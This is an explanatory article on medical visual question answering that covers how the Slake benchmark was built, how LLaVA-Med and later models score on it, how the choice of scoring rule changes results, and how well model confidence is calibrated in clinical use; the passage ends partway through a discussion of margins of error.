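# Medical visual question answering with multimodal language models: the Slake benchmark and the reliability of model confidence in clinical use

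## What medical visual question answering is and why confidence matters

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a written question about a medical image. The user supplies an image, such as a chest X-ray or one slice of a CT scan, and types a question. The answer may be a single word. Most other AI tools for medical images look for a set list of diseases or handle one organ, whereas a VQA system has to deal with whatever the user asks. In their survey of the field, *Medical Visual Question Answering*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) identify this freedom as what sets medical VQA apart.

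Researchers often test such systems on Slake, a collection of 642 radiology images with about 14,000 questions in English and Chinese. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the collection, shows one image with two of its questions. One is "Does the image contain left lung?", with the answer "Yes", and the other is "What is the function of the rightmost organ in this picture?", with the answer "Breathe".

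The lung question can be answered from the image alone, so Liu and colleagues label it "vision-only". They label the function question "knowledge-based" because the image doesn't show what an organ does. Lin and colleagues break that question into three steps. A system has to find the region that "rightmost" refers to, identify the organ there, and then state what that organ does. Left and right can also be confusing, because "left lung" means the patient's left, and radiologists by convention display the patient's left on the right-hand side of the image. The rightmost organ in a chest image is therefore normally the left lung.

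Questions are also either closed-ended or open-ended. A closed-ended question has a small fixed set of possible answers, often yes or no. An open-ended question calls for free text, which in Slake is usually a word or a short phrase. *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (Hartsock and Rasool, 2024) makes the same distinction and counts short multiple-choice lists and numeric ratings as closed-ended. This distinction is separate from the one between vision-only and knowledge-based questions. For example, "What organ system is imaged?" is open-ended but can be answered from the image alone.

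Random guessing gets about half of yes/no questions right but almost no open-ended ones. A score of 60% is therefore weak on yes/no questions but may be respectable on open-ended ones. A single average over both types hides this difference.

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Most current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes these models as consisting of an image encoder, a language model, and a component that connects the two.

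The image encoder turns the picture into numbers. A common type cuts the image into small square patches. If each patch is 16 pixels on a side, for example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all. The encoder converts each patch into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then adjusts every vector using the others. The vector for a grey patch near the edge of a chest X-ray then also carries information about the ribs and the heart around it.

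A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by its own vector. The connecting layer translates the encoder's vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. This layer can be as simple as a single grid of trainable numbers that multiplies each image vector and gives it the same length as a word vector, as in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on the general-purpose model LLaVA. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that appears often in work on Slake, builds on this design. The language model receives the translated image patches and the words of the question as one long sequence.

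The language model uses that sequence to compute the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Suppose that for the lung question it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and "No" 0.08, with the remaining 0.02 spread over all other tokens. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The model generates long explanations the same way as one-word replies.

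The software can always choose the most likely token, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case the same question may produce different answers on different runs. A probability of 0.90 for "Yes" means that "Yes" is a likely continuation of this sequence, given the model's training. Researchers have to measure whether it also means a 90% chance that the left lung is in the image.

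Lin and colleagues reviewed 46 older systems and found that 39 had the same four parts: an image encoder, a question encoder, a module that combined their outputs, and an answering component. The other seven used only the image, because their builders found the questions so uniform that the image was enough. Of the 46 systems, 33 chose from a fixed list of answers, eight generated text, and five could do either.

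When a system chooses its answer from a fixed list, the task becomes classification. In one competition, the question of which plane a scan was taken in had only 16 possible answers, so a system needed a score for each. Such a system can never give an answer outside the list. Liu and colleagues built Slake when choosing from a list was normal practice, and they made sure that every answer in the test set also appeared in the training set. A vision-language model can name a rare finding that is not on any list, but it can just as easily write a fluent phrase that has nothing to do with the image.

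### Intended uses and the main datasets

Liu and colleagues have three groups of users in mind: doctors who want a second opinion, medical trainees, and patients who want to understand their own results. The technology appeals to doctors because it could save them time. Lin and colleagues cite workload studies in which the average radiologist had three to four seconds for each CT or MRI image and took 27 phone calls a day from physicians and patients. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) gives a collapsed lung as an example of what trainees might ask about. A junior trainee may ask whether there is air around the lung, while a senior trainee can already see it and asks how large the pocket is, because its size affects whether to treat invasively.

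Many patients already use AI for their health. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, in which 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. It also cites an October survey by the Pew Research Center, in which about 78% of Americans were open to AI translating medical information for patients. Both polls concern health information in general, and neither shows how many people upload a scan and ask about it. Lin and colleagues also found no public dataset that represents the questions patients ask in a clinic.

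Three other datasets come up again and again beside Slake:

- VQA-RAD, the work of Lau and colleagues, has 315 radiology images and 3,515 questions that 15 volunteer clinical trainees wrote.
- PathVQA, by He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PathVQA*, has 4,998 pathology images and 32,799 questions, about half of them yes/no, which software generated from captions in textbooks and an online library.
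- VQA-Med is a series of competitions, and its 2019 edition, by Ben Abacha, Hasan and colleagues (2019), in *VQA-Med*, has 4,200 radiology images and 15,292 computer-generated questions about modality (the kind of scan), plane (the direction of the view), organ system and abnormality.

These numbers are small next to VQA 2.0, a well-known collection about everyday photographs, which has about 1.1 million questions by the count of He and colleagues. It is so large because almost anyone can write a question about an everyday photograph. Medical questions need medical authors, whose time is expensive. Generating questions from captions avoids that expense but may lower quality. *PathOPEN* (2026) reports that pathologists rated the answers in a new set, handwritten by two clinical pathologists, above those in a filtered version of PathVQA.

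The datasets also differ somewhat from clinical work. Lau and colleagues paired each question with a single image, although a modern scan is often a stack of images. Lin and colleagues add that clinicians don't need to ask about the modality or the organ examined, since the study record already contains both. A high score on such questions is evidence of basic competence, but poor evidence that a system can find a tumour.

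### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Yes/no answers are simple to score, but free-text answers require judgement. For example, when the question was which lobe a lesion was in and the correct answer was "right upper lobe", Lau and colleagues gave half a point for "right lung".

If a system gets 80 of 100 questions right, a doctor still can't tell from its accuracy whether the answer about her patient's scan is one of the 80 or one of the 20. She could check every answer against the image, but Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Just how sure are you?* that the system would then save her no time. They would rather have a model signal when an answer is uncertain, the way a colleague qualifies a recommendation, so that doctors can focus their checking on the doubtful cases.

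Confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Some systems state it in their output. For others, software calculates it, for example from how often repeated answers to the same question agree.

A model can attach a confidence score to any answer, right or wrong, so the score itself needs to be tested. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, about 40 of them are right. A model is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

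Besides good calibration, a doctor needs a model's right answers to come with higher confidence than its wrong ones. A model that is right 65% of the time and assigns 65% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help the doctor decide which answers to check.

A model's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models on questions pooled from VQA-RAD, VQA-Med 2019 and the English part of Slake. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 65.1%. A user who took that confidence literally would expect about 5 wrong answers in 100 but get about 35.

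Byun and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model assigns 90% confidence to a wrong diagnosis, leading the clinician to skip laboratory tests or delay the right treatment. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) report a real but milder confident error in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. They asked the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o 706 radiology questions, 15 times each, with random sampling on. They then grouped answers with the same meaning and scored how widely the answers were spread across the groups. A score of 0 means that all 15 answers agreed, the highest confidence this method can show. For one image, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer "Noncontrast MRI" with a score of 0.

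A clinician would probably catch that mistake, because the study record gives the type of scan. A wrong diagnosis is harder to catch. Wienholt and colleagues tried a rule that withholds any answer with a scatter score above 0.3. It kept only 11 of the answers to the 125 questions about abnormalities, and seven of those 11 were wrong, based on their accuracy figure.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, warn that an underconfident model can also do harm, because it may lead doctors to overlook correct advice. Wienholt and colleagues also describe a correct answer from GPT-4o that had a scatter score of 0.5, so the 0.3 rule would have withheld it from the clinician.

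GPT-4o answered 51.7% of the 706 questions correctly, or about 365. The filter let through 334 answers, of which 76.3%, or about 255, were correct. This raised the accuracy of the answers that reached the user by almost 25 percentage points, but the filter also discarded about 110 correct answers, about 30% of the model's correct answers. About 79 wrong answers still reached the user.

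## How the Slake dataset was built and what it covers

Because a Slake score depends on the questions as well as the model, interpreting a score of 85% requires knowing which images and questions are in the dataset and how closely they resemble those a doctor sees in practice.

Liu and colleagues spent more than half a year building Slake at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and two hospitals in Sichuan, China, and presented it at a biomedical imaging symposium in April 2021. To their knowledge, VQA-RAD was then the only manually annotated medical VQA dataset. They designed Slake to include labels showing where organs and tumours lie in an image and questions that require outside medical knowledge, both of which VQA-RAD lacked.

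### Images and their labels

The images come from three public collections. Liu and colleagues picked 179 chest X-rays at random from ChestX-ray8, a US National Institutes of Health collection, and kept their disease labels. The other 463 images are CT and MRI slices, each a single cross-section from a full scan. They come from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon and CHAOS, two collections for training software to outline organs and tumours. The CHAOS scans are of healthy abdomens and add normal cases to the diseased ones.

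Slake has 282 CT slices (44%), 181 MRI slices (28%) and 179 X-rays (28%), and no pathology or dermatology images. Some later papers describe the dataset incorrectly. Mishra, Silpasuwanchai and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers in Integrating Medical Visual Question Answering into Radiology Workflows*, list the source of the images as MedPix, the database behind VQA-RAD. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gaps*, write that Slake includes pathology and dermatology images.

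Slake has 219 images of the chest, 201 of the abdomen, 140 of the head, 41 of the neck and 41 of the pelvic cavity. Liu and colleagues included more images of the body parts with more organs and diseases. All the X-rays are of the chest, and all the MRI slices are of the head or abdomen. Slake has no images of arms, legs or breasts, so a high score is no evidence that a model can spot a broken wrist or read a mammogram.

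Experienced physicians then marked the organs and diseases in each image with ITK-SNAP, a program for outlining structures in scans. Each image has a segmentation mask, which records which organ or disease each pixel belongs to, and bounding boxes, which are rectangles that show roughly where each object is. According to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for SLAKE*, the mask is a second picture in which each structure has its own pixel value, and a lookup file matches these values to names such as "Liver" or "Left Kidney".

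The labels cover 39 organs and 12 diseases. The diseases are mostly cancers of organs such as the brain, liver, kidney and lung, and chest conditions such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung).

With these labels, researchers can test whether a model locates an organ correctly as well as whether it answers correctly. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) used the organ boxes to create 418 instructions such as "Locate the liver.", each with the rectangle a model should return. VQA-RAD and PathVQA have no bounding boxes, so the same test would not work on them.

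### The knowledge graph

Answering "Which organs in this image belong to the digestive system?" requires facts that the scan doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues stored such facts in a knowledge graph, a collection of statements that each link two things by a named relation. They wrote each statement as a triplet of head, relation and tail, such as <Heart, Function, Promote blood flow>.

They started with about 52,600 medical triplets from OwnThink, a large knowledge base built on Wikipedia, and kept the ones about organs and related diseases. They then removed by hand some conditions that medical images don't show, such as gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). Finally, they applied two rules:

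- A triplet about an organ must give its function or the body system it belongs to.
- A triplet about a disease must give its symptoms, location, causes, treatment or prevention.

This left 2,603 triplets in English and 2,629 in Chinese, so each language has about 5% as many as the starting set.

The filtering wasn't strict. One published example is <Duodenum, Length, 20-25cm>, which gives neither a function nor a body system. Other examples are too general to help a doctor. The graph lists the treatment for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) as "Medication" and the prevention of atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) as "Exercise". A model that gives these answers matches the graph, but a patient with an enlarged heart needs to know which medication to take and whether it suits the cause.

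### How doctors wrote the questions

Doctors wrote the questions using software that suggested candidates. Liu and colleagues prepared a template for each of the five body parts and filled it with candidate questions under ten content types, such as modality, position and colour. For a head image, the candidates under "organ" might include "Is this a study of the head?" and "What organ system is imaged?". A doctor could choose a candidate, amend it or rewrite it.

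The wording of the questions is quite repetitive, although Liu and colleagues argue that this freedom makes them diverse. An English-only copy of Slake on the data-sharing site Hugging Face has 597 distinct question wordings. If that figure covers all 7,033 English questions, each wording appears about 12 times on average. In the preview of that copy, the questions for 11 images in a row begin with the same two, "What modality is used to take this image?" and "Which part of the body does this image belong to?". The doctors seem to have accepted many suggestions unchanged.

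The Chinese template had its own candidate questions, so the Chinese questions aren't translations of the English ones. A model may score higher in one language because the questions in that language are easier.

Each question also has a semantic label in the same three-part form as the graph. The label of a vision-only question has a placeholder called "vhead", which stands for something in the image, followed by two blanks. The digestive question has the label <vhead, belong to, digestive system>. A system can learn from these labels during training which questions need the graph and which words to look up in it.

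Liu and colleagues also tried to stop models from scoring well by always giving the most common answer. They paired "Is this a study of the abdomen?" with abdomen images half the time and with other images the other half, so "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often. Some open-ended questions can't be balanced with these images. All 463 CT and MRI slices are axial (horizontal if the patient were standing), so "What is the scanning plane of this image?" has the same answer for every slice.

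### What the questions are about

The table below gives the number of questions of each content type across the training, validation and test sets combined. The shares are calculated from those counts.

| Content type | Questions | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | 3,041 | 21.7% | Does the picture contain liver? |
| Position | 2,678 | 19.1% | Which part of the body does this image belong to? |
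| Knowledge graph | 1,740 | 12.4% | Which organs in this image belong to the digestive system? |
| Abnormality | 1,696 | 12.1% | Is the lung healthy? |
| Modality | 1,492 | 10.6% | What modality is used to take this image? |
| Plane | 1,280 | 9.1% | What is the scanning plane of this image? |
| Quantity | 762 | 5.4% | How many kidneys are there in this image? |
| Colour | 647 | 4.6% | What color is the lungs in the picture? |
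| Size | 447 | 3.2% | What is the largest organ in the picture? |
| Shape | 245 | 1.7% | What is the shape of kidney in the picture? |
| **Total** | **14,028** | **100%** | |

The original paper has "Quality" where this table has "Quantity". "Quality" is probably a slip, because the test set Liu and colleagues released has a "quantity" type instead.

About 61% of the questions concern organ, position, modality or plane. Adding quantity, colour, size and shape brings the share to about 76%. A doctor can answer most of these questions before opening the image or at a glance. Some position questions may be more useful, since finding a tumour matters more than finding the liver. Only about 12% of the questions concern whether something is wrong with the patient.

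A model can therefore score well overall and still do poorly on questions about disease. For example, if a model gets 95% of the basic questions right, 70% of the knowledge questions and 50% of the abnormality questions, its overall accuracy is 0.755 × 95% + 0.124 × 70% + 0.121 × 50%, or about 86%.

Many clinicians see little use in the basic questions. Mishra and colleagues surveyed 50 clinicians in India and Thailand, who described questions about modality, size, colour or the presence of an organ as trivial in about 79% of their answers and as clinically applicable in only 8.5%. The survey is small and covers two countries, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they reviewed 68 studies. They classed nearly 60% of the questions in radiology VQA datasets as non-diagnostic, meaning that the answer doesn't contribute directly to a diagnosis.

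*SURE-VQA* (2024), a framework for testing how robust medical VQA models are to changes in their data, suggests that clinicians might prefer questions about prognosis or tumour spread, neither of which is among Slake's ten question types. Lin and colleagues trace this kind of mismatch to how researchers collect questions. For VQA-RAD, clinical trainees asked what came to mind when they saw an image. Slake's question types were set before any doctor saw an image, so the mix of questions may not match what people want to know.

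### Training, validation and test sets

Liu and colleagues divided the dataset by image, with 450 images for training, 96 for validation (tuning a model during development) and 96 for testing. All questions about an image are in the same set. If they had divided the questions instead, a model could have learned in training that an image contains a liver, and then faced a test question about the largest organ in the same image.

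They applied roughly the same 70:15:15 ratio within eight categories, such as head MRI and neck CT, so that the test set has about the same mix as the training set. This leaves very few test images in the smaller categories. The neck and pelvic cavity have 41 images each, so the test set has only about six of each.

| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 450 | 96 | 96 | 642 |
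| Questions, original paper | 9,849 | 2,109 | 2,070 | 14,028 |
| Questions, released version | 9,835 | 2,099 | 2,094 | 14,028 |
| English questions, released version | 4,919 | 1,053 | 1,061 | 7,033 |
| Open-ended English questions | 2,976 | 631 | 645 | 4,252 |
| Closed-ended English questions | 1,943 | 422 | 416 | 2,781 |

The original paper reports 2,070 test questions, but the released test set has 2,094. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) gives the released sizes of all three sets, which total the same 14,028 questions. Compared with the original paper, the release has 24 more test questions, 14 fewer training questions and 10 fewer validation questions. The reason is unclear, but the change is only about 1% of the test set.

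Many studies use only the English half. The English counts in the table come from *LLaVA-Med* (2023), the paper on the medical model of that name, which left out the Chinese questions so that its results would be comparable with earlier ones. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested models on all 2,094 test questions, English and Chinese. Two Slake scores may come from different sets of questions, so it helps to check the number of test questions before comparing them.

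About 61% of the English test questions are open-ended, although *PMC-VQA* (2023) counts only 224 possible answers in Slake. Every test answer also appears in training, so Slake cannot be used to test whether a model would recognise a disease missing from its training data. *LLaVA-Med* describes datasets with this overlap as unusual and warns that choosing from known answers may make a method seem to generalise better than it does.

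Sources differ on Slake's licence. Voxel51 and *Adapt or Calibrate?* give it as CC-BY-4.0, which allows reuse as long as the user credits the source. *HEMM* (2024), an evaluation of multimodal models on many datasets, gives the licence of the images as CC-BY-SA 4.0, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to share it on the same terms. *Adapt or Calibrate?* adds that rights to the images remain with the original sources, so a company that wants to redistribute them should check the terms of all three collections.

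### The first results, from 2021

Liu and colleagues tested Slake with a system typical of its time. An image network called VGG16 extracted features from the picture, and an LSTM network processed the question one word at a time. A stacked attention network then used the question to identify the relevant regions of the image in more than one pass, and a classifier picked an answer from the fixed list.

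This system answered 72.73% of vision-only English questions correctly, with 76.13% on closed-ended questions and 70.34% on open-ended ones. The gap is small, given how much guessing helps on yes/no questions. One likely reason is that many open-ended questions are as easy as naming the modality.

Liu and colleagues then used the physicians' masks. They trained the image network to reproduce the masks of the training images, so that it learned where organs and diseases were, before training the whole system to answer questions. Accuracy rose to 75.36%. Both percentages fit a test of 913 vision-only questions, with 664 right answers before the change and 688 after it, a gain of 24.

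For knowledge questions, they added the graph through a method called TransE. It represents each entity and each relation as a vector, and adjusts the vectors until, for every triplet in the graph,

head + relation ≈ tail.

Two numbers per vector are enough to show the idea, though real vectors are longer. Suppose training has given the liver the vector (2, 1), the kidney (6, 1) and the relation "belong to" (1, 3). Liver plus "belong to" is (3, 4), so the digestive system must lie there. Kidney plus "belong to" is (7, 4), where the urinary system lies.

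The system handles "Which organs in this image belong to the digestive system?" in four steps:

1. It classifies the question as knowledge-based.
2. Two LSTMs read the question. One predicts the relation, "belong to", and the other predicts the tail, "digestive system".
3. The system looks up both vectors and subtracts to find the head: (3, 4) − (1, 3) = (2, 1).
4. It combines this vector with the features of the image and the question, and the classifier picks an answer.

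The result of step 3 matches the liver. But the stomach also belongs to the digestive system, so training moves its vector towards (2, 1) as well. The graph can therefore supply the concept of a digestive organ, but the system must still use the image to identify which digestive organs are in this slice.

The subtraction works only when the question contains the tail. In "What is the function of the rightmost organ in this picture?", the tail is the answer, and the head must come from the image. Liu and colleagues don't explain how their system handles such questions.

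Adding the graph raised accuracy on English knowledge questions from 70.27% to 72.30%, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the graph helps. The English test set has 1,061 questions, of which 148 are knowledge questions and 913 are vision-only. The percentages fit 104 and 107 right answers out of 148, a gain of three. Even if the graph corrected three mistakes and caused none, the gain could easily be luck, since three coin flips all land the same way one time in four. For Chinese, they report 75.01% with the graph and no figure without it.

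Liu and colleagues considered an accuracy of around 73% far too low for practical use in medicine. Later models score much higher on the same questions.

### Limits of the design

A model tested on Slake gets a single slice of a CT scan as a fixed JPEG, whereas a radiologist can scroll through the whole stack and adjust the contrast. A round spot in one slice may be a nodule or a blood vessel seen in cross-section, and the neighbouring slices would usually show which. One image is often not enough for X-rays either. Mishra and colleagues cite guidance from the American College of Radiology that an accurate diagnosis from X-rays requires at least two views.

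Slake also has no patient history. A doctor reads a shadow on the lung differently in a patient with a fever than in a heavy smoker who is losing weight. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding the patient's medical history improved accuracy on RadVisDial, a collection of question-and-answer dialogues about chest X-rays. In the survey by Mishra and colleagues, 87% of the clinicians named the lack of patient history or medical knowledge as a concern about current systems. Slake's knowledge graph supplies some medical knowledge, but only general facts.

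Slake's repeated wording is a further weakness, because doctors phrase the same question in different ways. Ma and colleagues used a language model to reword Slake's questions, turning "Where is the liver?" into alternatives such as "Locate the liver" and "Which area of the image does the liver occupy?" A model could do well on the original wording and still fail on one of these, and testing it on the original questions alone would not reveal the failure.

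The test set is also smaller than its 1,061 English questions suggest, because they concern only 96 images, about 11 questions each. A model that misreads an image may get several of those questions wrong at once. Liu and colleagues don't state whether each slice came from a different patient. If some patients contributed several slices, the training and test sets could contain near-identical images, even though no single image is in both.

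## Testing LLaVA-Med and later models on Slake

LLaVA-Med, which a Microsoft team introduced in June 2023, writes its answers one token at a time instead of picking them from a fixed list, as the 2021 system did. LLaVA-Med's published scores on the same Slake test set range from 13% to 87%, mostly because the team tested the model at different stages of training.

### How Microsoft trained LLaVA-Med

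The team started from LLaVA, the general-purpose model, which was poor at interpreting medical images. Given a chest X-ray of a patient with a breathing tube, LLaVA described "a ribcage with wires coming out of it". The team adapted the model using PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million figures and captions from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers.

The first stage of training used 600,000 of these figures. In each example, the model had to describe a figure, and the target answer was the original caption. The team froze the image encoder and the language model, so training changed only the layer connecting them. *LLaVA-Med* compares this stage to expanding the model's vocabulary, because it links the features of medical images to words the language model already has.

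A model with only this training answers questions poorly. After one pass through the 600,000 pairs, it got 13.46% of Slake's closed-ended questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. The team suggests that training on a single task, captioning, may weaken a model's ability to follow other instructions. The model may have described the image when the question called for a yes or no.

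The second stage used conversations about 60,000 figures: chest X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and two kinds of pathology image. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the conversations as if it could see each figure, but it received only the caption and any sentences in the paper that mentioned the figure. For one CT scan, the caption described a large lesion in the upper right lung that probably extended into the chest wall. GPT-4 wrote questions such as "Where is the lesion located?" and took the answers from the same text. The team then trained the connecting layer and the language model on these conversations and kept the image encoder frozen.

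This method is cheap because doctors don't have to write anything. The two stages took about 15 hours on eight GPUs. However, GPT-4 couldn't check whether a finding was visible in the figure, and captions often contain information from elsewhere. The caption in the example also identifies the lesion as the patient's primary tumour, which takes more than one CT image to establish.

In the optional third stage, the team fine-tuned LLaVA-Med on the training questions of one benchmark at a time. For Slake, these were the 4,919 English questions. The team then tested the model on the same benchmark's test set. For closed-ended questions, they listed the possible answers in the prompt.

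Later papers often use the name LLaVA-Med for a different model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, tested LLaVA-Med v1.5, which is built on a newer language model, Mistral-7B. Without fine-tuning on the benchmarks, v1.5 averaged 38.7% across Slake, VQA-RAD and PathVQA, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 58.1%. Studies of LLaVA-Med's calibration have also used v1.5, so the 2023 Slake scores don't describe the model in those studies.

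### The 2023 scores, with and without fine-tuning

The table below gives the main results for the 2023 model. Open-ended recall is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer, averaged over the questions. A pass is one run through Slake's training questions.

| Model | Fine-tuning on Slake | Open-ended recall | Closed-ended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 26.82% | 50.24% |
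| LLaVA-Med | None | 39.17% | 52.16% |
| LLaVA-Med | 1 pass | 70.58% | 54.57% |
| LLaVA-Med | 3 passes | 80.57% | 64.18% |
| LLaVA-Med | 15 passes | 83.08% | 85.34% |
| LLaVA-Med, biomedical image encoder | None | 39.73% | 54.33% |
| LLaVA-Med, biomedical image encoder | 9 passes | 87.11% | 86.78% |

Without fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med answered 217 of the 416 closed-ended questions correctly. Most of these are yes/no questions, so random guessing would have given about 208 correct answers. The medical training had therefore barely improved the model's yes/no answers on Slake, although it had raised open-ended recall by about 12 points.

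Open-ended recall rose by 31 points after one pass of fine-tuning, while closed-ended accuracy hardly changed until later. One likely reason is that a model can quickly learn the short answers Slake expects, such as "CT" or "Abdomen", but needs more than the usual answers to decide whether a particular lung is healthy.

A score without fine-tuning estimates how well a model handles questions from a source it hasn't trained on, as it would have to in a hospital that installs it unmodified. A score with fine-tuning estimates how well a model does after training on thousands of questions written by the same doctors, from the same templates, and about images from the same collections as the test questions. To get a similar benefit, a hospital would have to write and check several thousand questions of its own.

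An experiment in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* suggests that much of the gain from fine-tuning on Slake is specific to Slake. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available general model, on 5,972 Slake questions and 1,793 VQA-RAD questions. Its open-ended score rose from 37.2% to 80.0% on Slake but fell from 38.1% to 29.0% on VQA-RAD, despite the training on both. If the model had only become better at reading scans, both scores should have risen. The researchers conclude that it had specialised in Slake's style of answer.

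The 2023 results on open-ended questions are also hard to compare with those of older systems. LLaVA-Med's 87.11% was a record for Slake, ahead of 84.30% for an earlier model. But the earlier systems chose from a list of known answers and were marked right or wrong, whereas LLaVA-Med wrote freely and got partial credit for matching words. On closed-ended questions, where both kinds of system are scored on accuracy, LLaVA-Med scored lower than M2I2, a specialist model from 2022 that had reached 91.10%.

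### What a tester has to decide before scoring

Testing a model on Slake involves several choices that affect the result, and the first is the language. EvalScope, a tool that runs Slake automatically, scores open-ended and closed-ended questions separately in English and Chinese, then averages the four results, weighted by the number of questions. A single score for all 2,094 questions can hide the fact that a model does well in English and badly in Chinese.

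A model may also answer in a different language from the question. The Microsoft team asked LLaVA-Med in Chinese how a Slake image had been taken, although its medical training contained no Chinese. It replied with a long English paragraph that correctly identified the image as a CT scan. A human reader would accept that answer, but a program that compares it with a one-word reference would mark it wrong.

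A tester who tries several versions of a model should pick one using Slake's validation questions and run only that one on the test set. LLaVA-Med's closed-ended test accuracy was 84.86% after 9 training passes, 85.34% after 15 and 83.17% after 18. These differences are small, and some of them are luck. If a tester runs many versions on the test set and reports the best, the reported score will partly reflect that luck.

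The prompt also varies between tests. EvalScope requires a single word or phrase on a last line that begins with "ANSWER:". *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* used a prompt for brief answers to closed-ended questions and descriptive answers to open-ended ones. In *Separating Capability from Confidence*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked for short reasoning, one final answer and a confidence figure, each in its own tags, and counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the answer tags. A low score under such a prompt can mean that the model can't read the image or that it can't follow the format, so testers should report how many replies the software could not parse.

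Failures can also come from the test software. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* reports rerunning the commercial models because an earlier run had exceeded a usage quota and recorded empty replies. Without the rerun, the models would have lost points for questions they never answered.

The last choice before scoring is whether to fine-tune the model on Slake, but its developers may already have included Slake's public training questions in its general training. *Aloe-Vision* (2026) presents a family of openly available medical models trained without any Slake examples, and argues that this gives a fairer estimate of how well they generalise. A tester who runs a different medical model without fine-tuning it may believe that it was not trained on Slake, when its training included thousands of Slake questions.

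### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose the correct answer is "left lung" and the model answers "right lung". LLaVA-Med's rule for open-ended questions is token recall:

recall = words of the correct answer that appear in the model's answer ÷ words in the correct answer.

The answer contains "lung" but not "left", so it scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. (The software counts tokens rather than words, but the score is the same for these short words.) A doctor would score it 0, because treating the wrong lung could be disastrous.

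Token recall also doesn't penalize extra words. Suppose the question is "What is the largest organ in the picture?" and the correct answer is "Liver". A model that replies "The image shows the liver, spleen, stomach and both kidneys" earns a full point without answering the question. This gives an advantage to models that write long answers.

Exact match is much stricter. The software first normalises both answers, removing differences that don't affect the meaning, and then gives one point if they are identical and none otherwise. Xie and colleagues convert both answers to lower case, strip punctuation and one leading "the" or "a", and treat most singulars and plurals as the same. They also accept a short list of equivalents, such as "CT" for "computed tomography". Their rules never treat left and right as equivalent, so "right lung" scores 0 against "left lung".

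Exact match also rejects good answers. EvalScope's guide gives the example of "Right Side", which fails when the reference is "Right", and "T2-weighted" fails when the reference is "T2", a type of MRI scan. For some knowledge questions, the reference is a list of treatments that the model has to reproduce word for word. The guide warns testers to expect low scores on these questions.

A third option is to have another language model judge whether the model's answer means the same as the reference. The judge can accept "Right Side", but the result depends on the tester's choice of judge and instructions. EvalScope offers a judge that re-checks only the answers that failed exact match, so it can raise the score but never lower it. The guide describes this score as "not directly comparable" to published ones.

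The table below shows the three rules applied to four answers. The last column gives the verdict a careful judge should reach, though a real judge may reach a different one.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | Token recall | Exact match | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lung | The left lung. | 1 | 1 | Right |
| Left lung | Right lung | 0.5 | 0 | Wrong |
| Right | Right side | 1 | 0 | Right |
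| Liver (largest organ) | The image shows the liver, spleen, stomach and both kidneys | 1 | 0 | Wrong |

Token recall gives too much credit in two of the four cases, and exact match gives too little in one. If a model confused left and right in this way on 60 of the 645 open-ended questions, it would still get 30 points under token recall, which would add about 4.7 percentage points to its score.

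Kim and colleagues picked out the questions in Slake, VQA-RAD and PathVQA that depend on side or position. LLaVA-Med v1.5 answered only 26.6% of them correctly, compared with 49.8% of questions about the type of scan.

Some researchers write their own scoring rule. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* uses a list of synonyms and accepts an open-ended answer if half the words match, or 30% for answers longer than three words. It also penalises confusing left and right, because "right lung" would otherwise pass as "left lung" with half its words matching. The researchers call the result "recall", but it isn't the recall that the LLaVA-Med team measured. They acknowledge that they haven't checked their rule against human judgement.

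A tester can avoid much of this trouble by saving the model's raw answers. Scoring the same answers under two or three rules takes little extra work, and a large gap between the scores suggests that the wording of the answers affects the results as much as their content does.

### How much of a score is luck

A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. With a different sample, the same model would have got a slightly different score. For a model that gets 85% of Slake's 416 closed-ended questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is

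1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 416) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points either way. The model's accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 81.6% to 88.4%.

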